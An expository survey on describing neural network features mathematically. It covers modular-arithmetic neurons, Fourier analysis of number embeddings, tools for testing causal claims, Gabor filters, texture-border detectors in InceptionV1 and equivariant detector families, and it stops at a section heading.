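# Mathematical and geometric descriptions of neural network features that have no everyday names

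## What can describe a network feature that has no everyday name?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many small calculations called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. When the activation is high, researchers say the neuron fires.

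A layer with 4,000 neurons produces 4,000 activations for every input. If we treat these activations as coordinates, each input is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. We can then study the layer geometrically, for example by asking which inputs lie close together and what line or curve they fall along.

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in models such as Llama 3, whole numbers up to 999. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, that starts as the embedding. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, which are scores for each possible next token, and then into probabilities.

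A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define it as a function that maps some of the possible inputs to a number or a short list of numbers. Their simplest example maps a number token to its value. The definition doesn't require the function to have a name in English.

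*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) notes that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a feature may be a pattern across many neurons. One popular way to find such patterns is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a candidate feature whose meaning someone still has to work out, and a typical dictionary has between 16,384 and 262,144 items, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

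### Labels from examples

Researchers usually describe a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they share. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a feature whose top inputs include "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" stands for mathematics. Similarly, top inputs like "freind", "adress" and "recieve" show that a feature stands for typing errors.

Nobody can read a hundred thousand such lists, so language models now read most of them. *Circuit Insights* (2025) traces the practice to work by Bills and colleagues in 2023, in which GPT-4 described each neuron in GPT-2 from the text that activated it most, then tried to predict the neuron's activations from the description. The descriptions depend a good deal on the instructions given to the labelling model. Under one set of instructions, reproduced in an appendix to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*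 (2026), the model receives ten tokens with the highest activation and fifteen with none, each with five tokens of context on either side, and must state the main pattern in fewer than 20 words. The example patterns are a repeated word, words of similar meaning, and punctuation. A model that follows these instructions will probably describe a topic or a turn of phrase.

Researchers who label neurons in vision networks have extended the vocabulary somewhat. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes one method that allows labels such as "cat OR dog" and another that allows weighted sums, such as three parts dog to two parts cat. These labels use some logic and arithmetic, but only to combine words.

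Kim and colleagues also sort ordinary labeling failures by cause. A label may miss a suffix, topic or tone that the feature's examples share. Two features may split one concept at an arbitrary place. A feature may also be noisy, meaning its examples have no coherent pattern. The noisy category deserves some suspicion, because a reader who looks only for words and topics could put a regular feature there.

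### A neuron that fires on 3, 10, 17, 24 and 31

Suppose a neuron fires on the number tokens 3, 10, 17, 24 and 31 and on no other number below 35. These are the whole numbers below 35 that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Everyday descriptions fit less well. Three of the five are prime and two are even, so neither word covers them all. "Small numbers" does, but it also covers thirty others that don't activate the neuron. In any 31-day month, these dates all fall on the same weekday, but dates can't describe numbers above 31, and the neuron may fire on some of those too.

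The exact description is "remainder 3 after division by 7", or $n \equiv 3 \pmod 7$. It gives a definite answer for every whole number. The neuron should fire on 38, 45 and 1,004 but not on 36, so we can check its responses and count any errors. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested rules of this sort on neurons in Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta. They compared the arithmetic problems that activated a neuron most strongly with those that fitted a candidate rule, and accepted the rule if the overlap exceeded 0.6. That threshold is fairly generous, but a phrase such as "numerical values and calculations" is hard to test against any threshold.

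*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose contributions to an addition depend on the last digit of the sum. Arora, Wu and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then scored each neuron on how well its estimated contribution to the answer separated sums ending in a given digit from all other sums. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score of 1 means that every sum with that last digit drew a larger contribution than every sum without it. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron scoring above 0.93. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999, and its automatic label concerns the conjunction "and" before lists. A neuron that scored 0.990 for sums ending in 7 has a label about the format of years, with 2017 among its examples. Both labels describe contexts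 in which the neurons do fire, but they leave out the last digit of the sum, which is what matters for addition.

The same search by Arora and colleagues found only two neurons for other divisors, one that tracks whether a sum is odd and one that tracks divisibility by 5. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The remainder-3 neuron above is invented, and the search found no neurons that track remainders modulo 7 in this model on this task.

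A feature can have more than one exact description. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) considers a neuron that fires on results with remainder 4 after division by 5, and suggests that it may really be part of the machinery for the units digit. Both descriptions fit every input, because a number has remainder 4 exactly when it ends in 4 or 9, but they lead to different expectations about the rest of the network.

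In *Position*, a paper on causal claims about networks, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) allow that a network may contain structure that people have no words for, and that describing it may take new words. The remainder example suggests another source of vocabulary in mathematics, which already has a large stock of terms.

### Waves and circles

A remainder repeats, and the natural language for things that repeat is that of waves. A wave's period is how far it runs before repeating. Its frequency is how many times it repeats in a given range, so a wave of period 7 has frequency 5 over a list of 35 numbers, or 1/7 per step. Its phase is where in the cycle it starts. Consider

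$$f(n) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi (n-3)}{7}\right).$$

The wave has a period of 7, and its phase puts the peaks at 3, 10, 17 and so on, where its value is 1. The value is 0.62 one step from a peak, −0.22 two steps away and −0.90 three steps away. One wave and one threshold are enough to build the invented neuron. Subtracting 0.7 from the wave and replacing negative results with zero gives 0.3 on every number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and 0 on all other numbers.

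A single wave does lose information, however. The value of $\cos(2\pi n/7)$ is 0.62 at both $n=1$ and $n=6$. The matching sine wave tells the two apart, since it is 0.78 at 1 and −0.78 at 6. Taken together the two values form a point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{7}\right)$$

on a circle, and the point goes round once every seven steps. Numbers with the same remainder land on the same spot. Engels and colleagues use this formula for the days of the week, and the same formula with 12 in place of 7 for the months. Addition becomes rotation: adding 2 to $n$ turns the point through two sevenths of a circle, wherever it started.

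Combining the two coordinates into one complex number, $e^{i\theta} = \cos\theta + i\sin\theta$ with $i^2=-1$, shortens the notation. Multiplying by $e^{i\varphi}$ rotates the point by the angle $\varphi$. A complex wave is then a point that moves around the circle at a steady rate as $n$ increases.

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any finite list as a sum of such waves. For a list $x_0,\dots,x_{N-1}$ it computes

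$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}, \qquad k = 0,\dots,N-1,$$

which measures how much of the wave with frequency $k$ the list contains. The list 4, 1, 2, 1 is short enough to do by hand, because with $N=4$ the multipliers are all 1, −1, $i$ or $-i$.

| $k$ | Multipliers for the four values | $X_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8 |
| 1 | 1, $-i$, −1, $i$ | 4 − $i$ − 2 + $i$ = 2 |
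| 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 4 |
| 3 | 1, $i$, −1, $-i$ | 4 + $i$ − 2 − $i$ = 2 |

Dividing by 4 and adding the waves gives $x_n = 2 + \cos(\pi n/2) + \cos(\pi n)$. The entries for $k=1$ and $k=3$ are the same wave turning in opposite directions, and together they make the first cosine. So the list is the sum of a constant 2, a wave of period 4 and a wave of period 2. At $n=2$, the sum is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, which matches the list.

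The invented neuron's activity on the numbers 0 to 34 can be written as a list of 35 entries, with 1 where it fires and 0 elsewhere. The transform of this list has 35 components, and 28 of them are exactly zero. The other seven, at $k = 0, 5, 10, \dots, 30$, all have size 5. Apart from the constant at $k=0$, they are the wave of period 7 and its overtones, the faster waves that fit a whole number of times into seven steps. The divisor 7 determines which components are nonzero, and the remainder 3 affects only their phases.

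The procedure is the same for embeddings, except that each number has a list of coordinates. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take the Fourier transform of each coordinate separately over the numbers 0 to 999, then add the squared magnitudes across coordinates to get the power at each frequency. A Fourier spike is a peak that stands out from the neighbouring frequencies.

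Why waves, though, and not some other set of building blocks? Take one complex wave, $w(n) = e^{2\pi i k n/N}$, and shift the input by $c$:

$$w(n+c) = e^{2\pi i k (n+c)/N}$$
$$\phantom{w(n+c)} = e^{2\pi i k c/N}\, w(n).$$

The factor in front depends on the shift $c$ but not on $n$, so shifting multiplies the whole wave by a constant of size 1, which changes its phase but not its size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the same identity for numbers that wrap around at a prime. Only waves are multiplied by a constant when shifted. If each step multiplies a list by $\lambda$, its value at $n$ must be $\lambda^n$ times its first value, and if the list wraps around after $N$ steps, then $\lambda^N = 1$, which makes it a wave.

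Suppose a calculation $L$ is linear and treats all positions alike, so that shifting before $L$ and shifting after $L$ give the same result. Then $(Lw)(n+c) = w(c)\,(Lw)(n)$, and setting $n=0$ shows that $Lw$ is $w$ times a fixed number. A calculation across $N$ positions therefore reduces to $N$ separate multiplications, one for each wave.

Many problems stay the same after a shift. For example, an edge in a picture is still an edge if it moves, which is one reason to expect vision networks to contain Gabor filters, which are waves that fade out with distance. Addition modulo a fixed number is itself a shift, and small networks trained on it do use waves. Language models appear to place numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line. Shifts are a reason to look for waves, but they don't guarantee that a network uses them, because real networks are not linear, pictures have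 borders and ordinary numbers do not wrap around.

### From a pattern to an algorithm

A formula can describe a pattern exactly even if the network never uses that pattern, so its precision is not evidence of the pattern's role. Researchers have separate tools for testing whether the pattern plays a role in the network.

Principal components are the directions along which a cloud of activation points varies, ranked from most variation to least. Researchers often spot a circle by plotting the points along two of these directions, which may not be the first two. Engels and colleagues usually found their circles in the second and third, because the first tracked overall intensity. A probe is a simple model, often a linear classifier, trained to predict some quantity from the activations, such as $n$ modulo 7. Ablation sets part of the activity to zero or to its average to see what the network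 can no longer do. Activation patching copies activity from a run on one input into a run on another to check whether the output changes as predicted.

With these tools one can support four claims of rising strength about a mathematical pattern:

1. The pattern is present in the activations or embeddings.
2. A probe can read it off.
3. The network uses it, so that changing it changes the output.
4. A stated algorithm explains how the network uses it.

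Embeddings can have strong Fourier power at a given period even when a linear probe cannot read the corresponding information from them. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer's. Yet on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), a linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings and did no better than chance on the LSTM's.

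A construction adapted from their proof gives each number $n = r + 7m$, with remainder $r$, the one-dimensional embedding $r + Bm$. If $B$ is 0.01, the first few dozen numbers with remainder 3 sit at or just above 3, and a probe can easily separate the remainders. If $B$ is 100, 3 and 4 stay at 3 and 4, but 10 and 11 move to 103 and 104. The remainders are interleaved, so no simple boundary separates them. The power at period 7 is the same in both cases because it depends only on the distances between the average positions of the seven groups, while a probe also needs each group to be compact.

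A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that high accuracy can come from information that is incidentally present. The later layers may have no weights that pick it up. Engels and colleagues mention an example, a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 that Hanna and colleagues found in a language model and that turned out to have no causal role. Joshi and colleagues use a ladder from causal inference, on which evidence of association does not justify a claim about intervention. They place automatic word labels on the bottom rung, association, because a good label only predicts when a feature fires. A mathematical description such as "remainder 3 after division by 7" also starts on that rung.

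Testing such a description requires intervening on the network. Nikankin and colleagues did this for their arithmetic rules. For each rule, such as "the first number is even", they took 100 problems that fitted it and 100 that did not, all of which the model had answered correctly. They then set the rule's neurons to zero. Accuracy generally fell more on the problems that fitted the rule, whereas general damage to the network should affect both groups equally. The average fall was 29 points from a starting accuracy of 95. Accuracy did not fall further partly because several unrelated rules contribute to each answer, and partly because some neurons fail to fire on problems that fit their rule.

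Interventions do not establish which algorithm a network uses. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), which argues for stating the assumptions behind causal claims, lists the assumptions of a patching experiment. The patched parts must account for all the causal routes to the output, and the patch must not activate a parallel route that is normally dormant. These assumptions can fail. In an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that Lin and Liu discuss, patching the supposedly correct direction produced the expected change in behaviour, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. Lin and Liu also checked ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating such assumptions, though they picked the papers by hand, so the result may not represent the whole field.

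The strongest claim about the invented neuron would describe an algorithm that uses it. In a model that answers questions of the form "What day is it $n$ days after Monday?", the embedding might place $n$ on a circle of period 7, the neuron might fire when the point is at remainder 3, and its output might raise the logit for Thursday. This account predicts that ablating the neuron will make the answers wrong for 3, 10 and 17 but not for 4 and 11, and that moving the point from remainder 3 to remainder 5 will change the answer from Thursday to Saturday. A stored table of seven answers would pass the same tests, so the account might still need work even if both predictions are correct. A better test would be to move the point halfway between remainders 3 and 4. If the network computes with the angle, Thursday and Friday should be about equally likely, whereas a table has no entry for that point.

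## How are edge, texture and frequency detectors in vision networks described?

A convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition before transformers, slides small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture. A first-layer neuron takes a weighted sum of the pixels under its filter, so it responds strongly to patches that look like its weights. The first layer is the easiest to describe with a formula because we can display the weights as a small picture and look for a function that matches it. In many networks, the picture shows a few parallel stripes that fade with distance from the centre. People usually call such a neuron an edge detector and describe its weights with a Gabor function.

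### The Gabor function

In the form that *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) uses to build artificial filters, the weight at the point $(x,y)$ is

$$g(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\psi\right),$$

$$x'=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta,\qquad y'=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta.$$

The cosine draws the stripes, and the exponential, a bell curve, fades them out. There are five parameters:

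- The orientation $\theta$ turns the whole pattern. The coordinate $x'$ runs across the stripes and $y'$ runs along them, so $\theta=0$ gives vertical stripes.
- The wavelength $\lambda$ is the distance from one bright stripe to the next.
- The phase $\psi$ sets where the stripes sit under the bell curve. At $\psi=0$ there is a bright stripe in the middle with a dark one on each side, which matches a bar. At $\psi=90°$ the middle is the border between a bright stripe and a dark one, which matches an edge.
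- The width $\sigma$ sets how far the bell curve reaches, and so how many stripes are visible.
- The elongation $\gamma$ stretches the bell curve along the stripes when it is below 1. At 0.5 the filter is twice as long as it is wide.

For example, a round, vertical filter can have $\theta=0$, $\psi=0$, $\gamma=1$, a wavelength of 10 pixels and a width of 4 pixels. This width is realistic, since *Object recognition in primates* (2024) sets it to 40% of the wavelength in a model of visual cortex cells. The filter's weight is 1 at the centre, 0 at 2.5 pixels to either side, −0.46 at 5 pixels and 0.04 at 10 pixels. The filter is therefore one bright stripe between two dark ones, with almost nothing beyond.

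Now let the image consist of stripes with the same wavelength, turned by an angle $\alpha$ from the filter's own. To get the response we multiply the filter by the image and add up over the plane. The product of the two cosines splits into two waves, and a bell curve of width $\sigma$ multiplied by a wave with frequencies $u$ and $v$ (in radians per pixel) adds up to $2\pi\sigma^2e^{-\sigma^2(u^2+v^2)/2}$. The result is

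$$R(\alpha)=\pi\sigma^2\left[e^{-\kappa(1-\cos\alpha)}+e^{-\kappa(1+\cos\alpha)}\right],\qquad \kappa=\left(\frac{2\pi\sigma}{\lambda}\right)^2\approx 6.32.$$

| Angle between stripes and filter | Response, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 0° | 100% |
| 10° | 91% |
| 30° | 43% |
| 45° | 16% |
| 90° | 0.4% |

At 0° the bright stripes fall on positive weights and the dark ones on negative weights, so every product is positive or zero. At 90° each bright stripe crosses nearly equal amounts of positive and negative weight, so the products mostly cancel.

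The other parameters matter just as much, and the name "edge detector" doesn't specify them. If we stretch the filter to $\gamma=0.5$, the response at 30° drops from 43% to 4%, though most people would call both filters vertical edge detectors. Stripes at the matching angle but half the wavelength also get about 4%. If we slide the matching stripes sideways, the response follows the cosine of the phase shift, so it is zero after a quarter of a wavelength and fully negative after half.

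### From signals to brain cells

The function comes from communication engineering. Gabor (1946), in *Theory of communication. Part 1*, objected that engineers described a signal either moment by moment or as a sum of endless waves, while people hear sounds that have both a time and a pitch. However, a signal confined to a shorter time has a less definite frequency, since the Fourier transform of a bell curve of width $\sigma$ is another bell curve, of width $1/(2\pi\sigma)$. Gabor found that a wave under a bell curve is the best possible compromise, because it occupies the smallest area on a plot of time against frequency. In the example filter, a width of 4 pixels gives a frequency spread of 0.04 cycles per pixel around a centre of 0.1, and halving the width would double the spread.

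In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to bars and edges at particular orientations. Some of these, which they called simple cells, behave roughly like the filters above. Light raises their firing rate in some regions of the visual field and lowers it in others. Marcelja proposed in 1980 that Gabor's signals describe these cells. Daugman extended the idea to two dimensions, where the trade-off is between precision in position and precision in orientation and stripe width.

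Jones and Palmer (1987) tested the proposal on cats. They fitted a two-dimensional Gabor function to the measured response map of each simple cell, and could not distinguish the remaining differences from random error. This is a strong result, though less so if the recordings were noisy, since noise can hide a poor fit. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, repeated the exercise on 70 cells in macaque monkeys, after discarding 37 others mainly because the eyes might have moved. The fits were again good, but the phases clustered near 0° and 90°, so the cells tended to be either bar-like or edge-like. Earlier work on cats had found phases spread evenly.

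Both results concern simple cells, which researchers select for their roughly linear responses. According to *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, many cells in the upper layers of the same area in awake macaques are highly selective for more complex patterns. The formula therefore describes simple cells well but the area as a whole poorly.

### Why natural images favour these filters

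A good fit doesn't explain why a brain or a network would develop this function. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, argued that a code's efficiency depends on the images it is likely to encode, and compared codes on pictures of trees, rocks and bushes.

Principal components don't pick up on edges, although they are an obvious candidate for an efficient code. Photographs have roughly the same statistics at every position, so by the argument about shifts in the previous section, their principal components are close to plain waves that cover the whole patch. Olshausen and Field pointed out in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) that the components look the same if one scrambles the phases of all the waves in the images. An edge is a place where waves of many lengths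 line up, so scrambling the phases destroys every edge but leaves the components unchanged.

Olshausen and Field looked for a sparse code instead, meaning one that describes each image with a few items from a large set, as the sparse autoencoders of the previous section do for activations. They wrote an image patch $I$ as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$ with coefficients $a_i$, and adjusted both to minimize a cost of the form

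$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\beta\sum_i\log\left(1+\frac{a_i^2}{s^2}\right).$$

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstructed patch. The second penalizes spreading the activity over many coefficients, where $\beta$ sets the weight of this term and $s$ is a fixed scale. With $s=1$, for example, coefficients of 1 and 1 give a penalty of 1.39, while 1.41 and 0 give only 1.10, although the sum of squares is 2 in both cases.

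Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cut from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns were small, striped and oriented, and together they covered the range of positions, angles and stripe widths. These shapes come from the photographs, because the cost function has no term for stripes or bell curves and the method found other shapes in other images. When they ran it on artificial images made of a few single pixels, full-width stripes or Gabor functions, it recovered whichever shape the images were made of.

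A small striped pattern at the right place and angle captures most of a short edge with one coefficient. Drawing the same edge with full-width waves takes many waves, because they must cancel everywhere else in the image patch, and drawing it pixel by pixel takes a coefficient for every pixel.

The learned patterns match real cells only approximately. They responded to a range of frequencies averaging 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling) and were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of 2 for simple cells. Olshausen and Field called this reasonably similar, but Ringach was less satisfied. Sparse coding and a related method, independent component analysis, both predicted filters with more stripes than he found in macaques, and neither produced many of the round, blob-like cells that are common there. He did not reject the principle, since the predictions depend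 on which images are used and how they are prepared.

### The first layers of trained networks

Image classifiers develop Gabor-like filters even though they are trained to name what is in a photograph, usually with no reward for sparse activity. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* that the first layer of every vision model they had examined consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. InceptionV1, a convolutional network from Google, is a partial exception because its filters are recognizable but messy. The researchers suspect that the training signal barely reached the first layer, because the network predates methods that make deep networks easier to train.

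*Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) fitted Gabor functions to the filters in a trained network's first layer and kept the 48 with the highest correlation for further analysis. This selection shows that some filters fit well, but not how well Gabor functions describe a typical filter. The network also had an extra filtering stage before this layer. Without that stage, round, unstriped filters appeared in the same layer.

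A more demanding test is to require a network to use the formula and measure how its accuracy changes. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) describes several networks trained with early filters that had to be Gabor functions. Their accuracy stayed close to that of the ordinary versions and was sometimes better. In AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, the restricted filters became blobs, edges and bars much like those the unrestricted network had learned. Gabor functions are therefore sufficient for the early filters in these networks. However, the later layers could adapt to the restriction during training, so the experiment doesn't show that the formula could replace the filters in an already trained network without loss of accuracy.

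Vision transformers are a harder case because they cut the image into square patches and treat each patch as a token, with no sliding filter built in. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained small transformers on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before birth. They then tested whether each layer gave similar activations to lines at similar angles, using ten orientations. The early layers of trained transformers passed, and did better after more training images, while untrained transformers failed in every layer. This shows that the trained networks' early layers are sensitive to orientation, but it doesn't give the shape of any filter, since a layer could pass with features that have no stripes, definite wavelength or bell curve.

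Dividing images into patches also affects which features transformers learn. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports human labels for about 6,600 features that sparse autoencoders extracted from three vision transformers. The early layers contained features for edges, curves and coarse textures, as in convolutional networks. But one first-layer feature responds to an L-shaped corner only when the corner lines up with the patch grid, and not when it straddles two patches. A convolutional network applies the same filter everywhere, so one formula covers all positions. A formula for this corner feature would also have to include the position of the grid.

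### Fifteen neurons that compare fine and coarse texture

Edge detectors are unsurprising in a vision network, but Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) had not expected the family of detectors they describe in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. They found fifteen of these neurons in mixed3a, a layer about a third of the way through InceptionV1. The neurons fire when one side of a patch has fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other is smooth or coarse (low spatial frequency).

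They checked this reading in three ways. First, they started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. The resulting images always had fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, even when they optimized the images to differ from each other as much as possible. Second, they collected the photographs that activated the neurons most. Many showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head, but others showed the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. A label based on the most common examples, such as "blurred background", would have been wrong for the music player and the watermark.

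For the third check, Schubert and colleagues used artificial images with one frequency on each side of a straight border. They varied the angle of the border and the ratio of the two frequencies, and recorded each neuron's response to each combination, a record called a tuning curve. Each of the fifteen neurons fired only for a limited range of angles, and together they covered the full circle.

Schubert and colleagues examined the weights to find out whether the detectors get their direction from earlier neurons that already have one or from how the network arranges earlier neurons that have none. They found that all the detectors draw on the same two groups of neurons in the previous layer, one that responds to fine textures in general and one that responds to coarse textures. The team then used a factorization method to compress each group into a single weighted sum, and tested the two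 sums on images with one uniform texture. Both sums depended little on the texture's angle, and each responded to a different range of frequencies.

If $H(p)$ and $L(p)$ are the amounts of fine and coarse texture at position $p$, a simplified detector computes

$$r=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_p w(p)\,\big[H(p)-L(p)\big]\Big),$$

where $w$ is positive on one side and negative on the other. With a weight of +1 on the left and −1 on the right, fine texture on the left and coarse on the right gives $1\times1+(-1)\times(-1)=2$. Fine texture on both sides gives $1-1=0$, and the reversed picture gives −2, which becomes 0. This is an edge detector, but for the fineness of texture instead of brightness. The real weights are only close to this symmetric pattern. The fine-texture group also responds slightly to bright greens and magentas, and at least one of its neurons has a spatial structure of its own that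 the simplified formula leaves out.

The next layer, mixed3b, seems to use the detectors mainly to help find the boundaries of objects. Of the twenty mixed3b neurons with the largest weights from the fifteen detectors, eight detect boundaries of some kind. One of these, for vertical boundaries, has strong positive weights from both left-facing and right-facing detectors, which makes sense because the object can be on either the sharp or the blurred side. Schubert and colleagues relied on the weights and the appearance of the later neurons, and did not ablate the fifteen neurons to see whether the network gets worse at finding boundaries. On the previous section's scale of claims, their account of what the network uses the feature for is therefore weaker than their well-supported account of how the network computes it.

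The same team also found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. Where they examined the weights, the detectors again combined a fine-texture part with a coarse-texture part.

### Similar cells in mice

Neuroscientists have since described cells in mice that look related. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded many neurons in the visual cortex, trained a network to predict their responses, used it to design images that should excite a given neuron, and showed such images to the mice. In the neurons they describe, one part of the receptive field responds to a fine texture even if the texture shifts, while the other part responds to a coarse pattern that has to stay in place. The resemblance to InceptionV1 is only partial, because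 the coarse side of InceptionV1's detectors responds to coarse texture in general.

Ding and colleagues also ran over a million crops from 11,788 photographs of birds through their predictive model. The crops with the highest predicted responses contained a bird's outline more often than random crops did, and the outline tended to follow the border between the neuron's two parts.

According to *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation*, a change of texture is an ambiguous cue because it can occur within one object, such as a plain shirt with a striped sleeve, and it is an open question whether mice separate objects at all or only textures. This is a reason for caution about concluding that mice and networks both use these cells to separate objects from backgrounds.

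### Where the formulas stop fitting

In InceptionV1, a plain Gabor function describes only the first-layer filters. The second layer contains what Olah and colleagues call complex Gabor detectors, which respond to an edge at a given angle regardless of its exact position or which side is dark. A single Gabor filter can't do this, because its response to a shift of $\varphi$ follows $\cos\varphi$ and the network replaces negative values with zero. But first-layer filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite signs, and adding the two responses gives $|\cos\varphi|$. This sum is still zero at a shift of a quarter wavelength. Adding a second pair, offset by a quarter wavelength, gives $|\cos\varphi|+|\sin\varphi|$, which always lies between 1 and 1.41. The network's detectors don't match this sum exactly, but they combine opposite filters in the same way.

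By the third layer, about a quarter of the neurons respond to single longer lines, and others respond to tiny curves and corners made of Gabor-like segments. Curve detectors become prominent in mixed3a, where a rule about rotation is more useful than a formula for each neuron. The boundary detectors in mixed3b combine edges, colour contrast, line endings and changes of texture. We can still describe them by listing their inputs and weights, but not with a short function of the pixels.

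Olah and colleagues also found many neurons in mixed3b that they could not describe simply. Some seemed to be early steps toward detecting animal body parts but also responded to many other things. These neurons are among the network's first 1,056, well before the layers that recognize whole objects.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also reports that people labelling transformer features had the most trouble in the middle layers. Its examples of difficult features include the narrow space between two objects and the vanishing point of a scene. Both are hard to recognize from a set of photographs, but a vanishing point has an exact definition, as the point where the images of parallel lines meet. A formula for it would start from the positions and angles of lines rather than from pixels, and earlier layers would have to supply those positions and angles.

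## How does one rule describe a whole family of rotated detectors?

One of a Gabor function's parameters is an angle, so changing that number turns a filter for vertical edges into a filter for diagonal ones. Neurons in later layers rarely have such a formula, but many still come in families whose members differ only by a rotation. If we understand one member and know the rule relating it to the rest, we don't have to study the others separately. Mathematicians call this kind of rule equivariance.

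### A rotated line and four detectors

Suppose a layer has four line detectors, which respond most to lines at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Let the detector for angle $\theta$ respond to a line at angle $\varphi$ with strength $\cos^2(\varphi-\theta)$, which is 1 if the angles agree and 0 if they differ by 90°.

| Angle of the line | 0° detector | 45° detector | 90° detector | 135° detector | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
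| 0° | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 22.5° | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2 |

When the line turns from 0° to 45°, every activation moves one column to the right, and the last one moves round to the first column. In general, a function $f$ from images to activations is equivariant if

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

for every transformation $g$ in some set, here the rotations by multiples of 45°. On the left, $g$ rotates the image $x$. On the right, $g$ reorders the activations. A function is invariant if $f(g\cdot x)=f(x)$, so that rotating the image changes nothing. The four detectors are equivariant and their sum is invariant. The sum tells us that a line is present, but we need the separate activations to find its angle.

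No reordering of the first row produces the last one, because 22.5° is only half a step. The activations still change predictably. Since $\cos^2(\varphi-\theta)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(2\varphi-2\theta)$, all four depend on the line only through $\cos2\varphi$ and $\sin2\varphi$. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and rotating the line by any angle rotates the point by twice that angle. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that a network can be equivariant without having a rotated copy of a neuron for every rotation.

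### The copies in InceptionV1

Convolutional networks are designed to be equivariant to shifts, so when an object moves across the picture, its activations move across the layer. InceptionV1 isn't designed to be equivariant to rotation, mirroring or colour changes, but Olah and colleagues found that it had learned many rotated, mirrored or recoloured copies of the same features. They saw at least some equivariance in every model they had studied that was trained on natural images.

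Rotated copies are most common in the early layers, where they include detectors for lines, curves and the fine-to-coarse borders described in the previous section. A line looks the same after half a turn, so the family of line detectors covers only 180°. Detectors for hatched textures repeat after 90°. Copies at different sizes are usually in different layers, with detectors for small circles in earlier layers and those for large circles in later ones. Other detectors respond to a spot of one hue surrounded by the opposite hue, and their copies differ in which hue is in the middle.

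Rotating a detector and changing its hues can have the same effect. A colour-contrast detector responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Moving both hues halfway round the colour wheel swaps them, which is the same as rotating the detector by 180°. Eight angles and eight hues therefore give 32 distinct detectors, not 64.

In the middle layers, rotated copies become rarer and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, become more common. This is probably because photographs often show dogs facing either way but rarely upside down. Some families fit the definition only loosely. For example, InceptionV1 has dog-head detectors for long and short snouts, but lengthening a snout isn't a simple operation on an image, and repeating it never restores the original snout.

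### One pattern in place of a table of weights

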